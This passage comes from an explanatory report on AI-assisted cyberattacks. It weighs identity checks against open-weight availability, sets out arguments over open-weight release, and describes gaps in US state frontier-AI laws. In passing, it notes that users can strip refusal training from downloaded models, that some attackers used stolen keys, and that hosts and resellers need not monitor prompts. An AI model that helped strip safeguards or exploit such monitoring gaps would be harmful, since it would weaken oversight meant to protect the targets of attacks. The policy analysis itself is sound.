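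Restricting access to a model gives defenders extra time only until attackers can get an equivalent one. Kimi K3 completed AISI's older cyber range once, about three months after a closed model first did, so defenders had about that long before attackers could download a model that could complete it even occasionally. A two-week preview is shorter, but it can be enough time to fix the flaws that early users find.

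### Strict controls and open-weight models

Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are attackers. A strict identity check blocks 80 of them and wrongly turns away 1% of the honest customers, or 999 people. If none of the 80 could switch to another model, the provider would turn away about 12 honest customers for each attacker it stopped. If 60 of them could switch to an open-weight model that was good enough, the check would stop only 20 attackers, and the provider would turn away about 50 honest customers for each one.

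Strict checks may still be worthwhile. If each attacker would have done $100,000 of damage, stopping the remaining 20 saves $2 million, or about $2,000 for every customer wrongly turned away. The result depends on how many attackers can switch to an open-weight model, which varies with the model being restricted. Strict checks prevent more harm on a flagship with no open-weight equivalent, because few attackers can switch. On a cheap model that several open-weight models match, they mostly inconvenience honest people, some of whom will also move to open-weight models, where no provider monitors their use.

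Supporters of open-weight models argue that competition between hosts keeps prices low, and that customers would lose this saving if governments restricted the models. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model without sending its files to anyone else. Researchers can examine the parameters and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a developer may retire a closed model at any time. Security teams also need a model that will write a working attack against their own systems, which closed models often refuse to do.

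The NCSC earlier forecast that capable open models would lower barriers for defenders as well as attackers, which supports part of this. But the NCSC's David Chismon recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't ready.

Critics answer that an open-weight release is permanent. Users can remove the refusal training, and the developer can't fix a dangerous ability discovered later. Withdrawing ARTEX achieved little once copies existed, and a downloaded model is just as easy to copy. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek's models is the critics' best evidence because it concerns what attackers actually use.

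In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed testing such arguments by asking how much risk an open model adds to what people could already do without it. The NCSC's finding that the attackers used only familiar methods suggests that the added risk per attack is modest. But an agent that makes the same attack 100 times cheaper can add a great deal of harm without any new methods. The records from this fall can't show what attackers would have done without open-weight models, though some would have used stolen keys, as several did anyway.

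The NCSC also found that basic security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. This supports spending more on defense, whichever side is right about open models, but small organizations often have nobody to do that work.

### How far the state laws reach

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws focus on the models' developers and largely leave out the companies that sell access to the models.

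California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law uses the same revenue threshold but requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

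OpenAI and Anthropic exceed the revenue threshold many times over. A low-cost developer may fall below the one for computation. A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens), a thirtieth of California's threshold. A model distilled from a much larger one can also stay below the threshold, because training the student takes far less computation than training the teacher did. Newer models from DeepSeek and its rivals may have used more.

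California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers that have trained a frontier model, so it doesn't cover a company that only hosts another developer's open-weight model, a marketplace such as OpenRouter, or an illicit reseller. None of them has a duty under the law to check customers' identities or monitor their prompts, even when renting a cheap open-weight model to an attacker.

California's reporting rules would also not cover most of the incidents recorded this fall. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The theft of 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions is far below those thresholds. Breach-notification laws cover such thefts, but they require the breached organization to report the loss, and it may never learn which model the attacker used.
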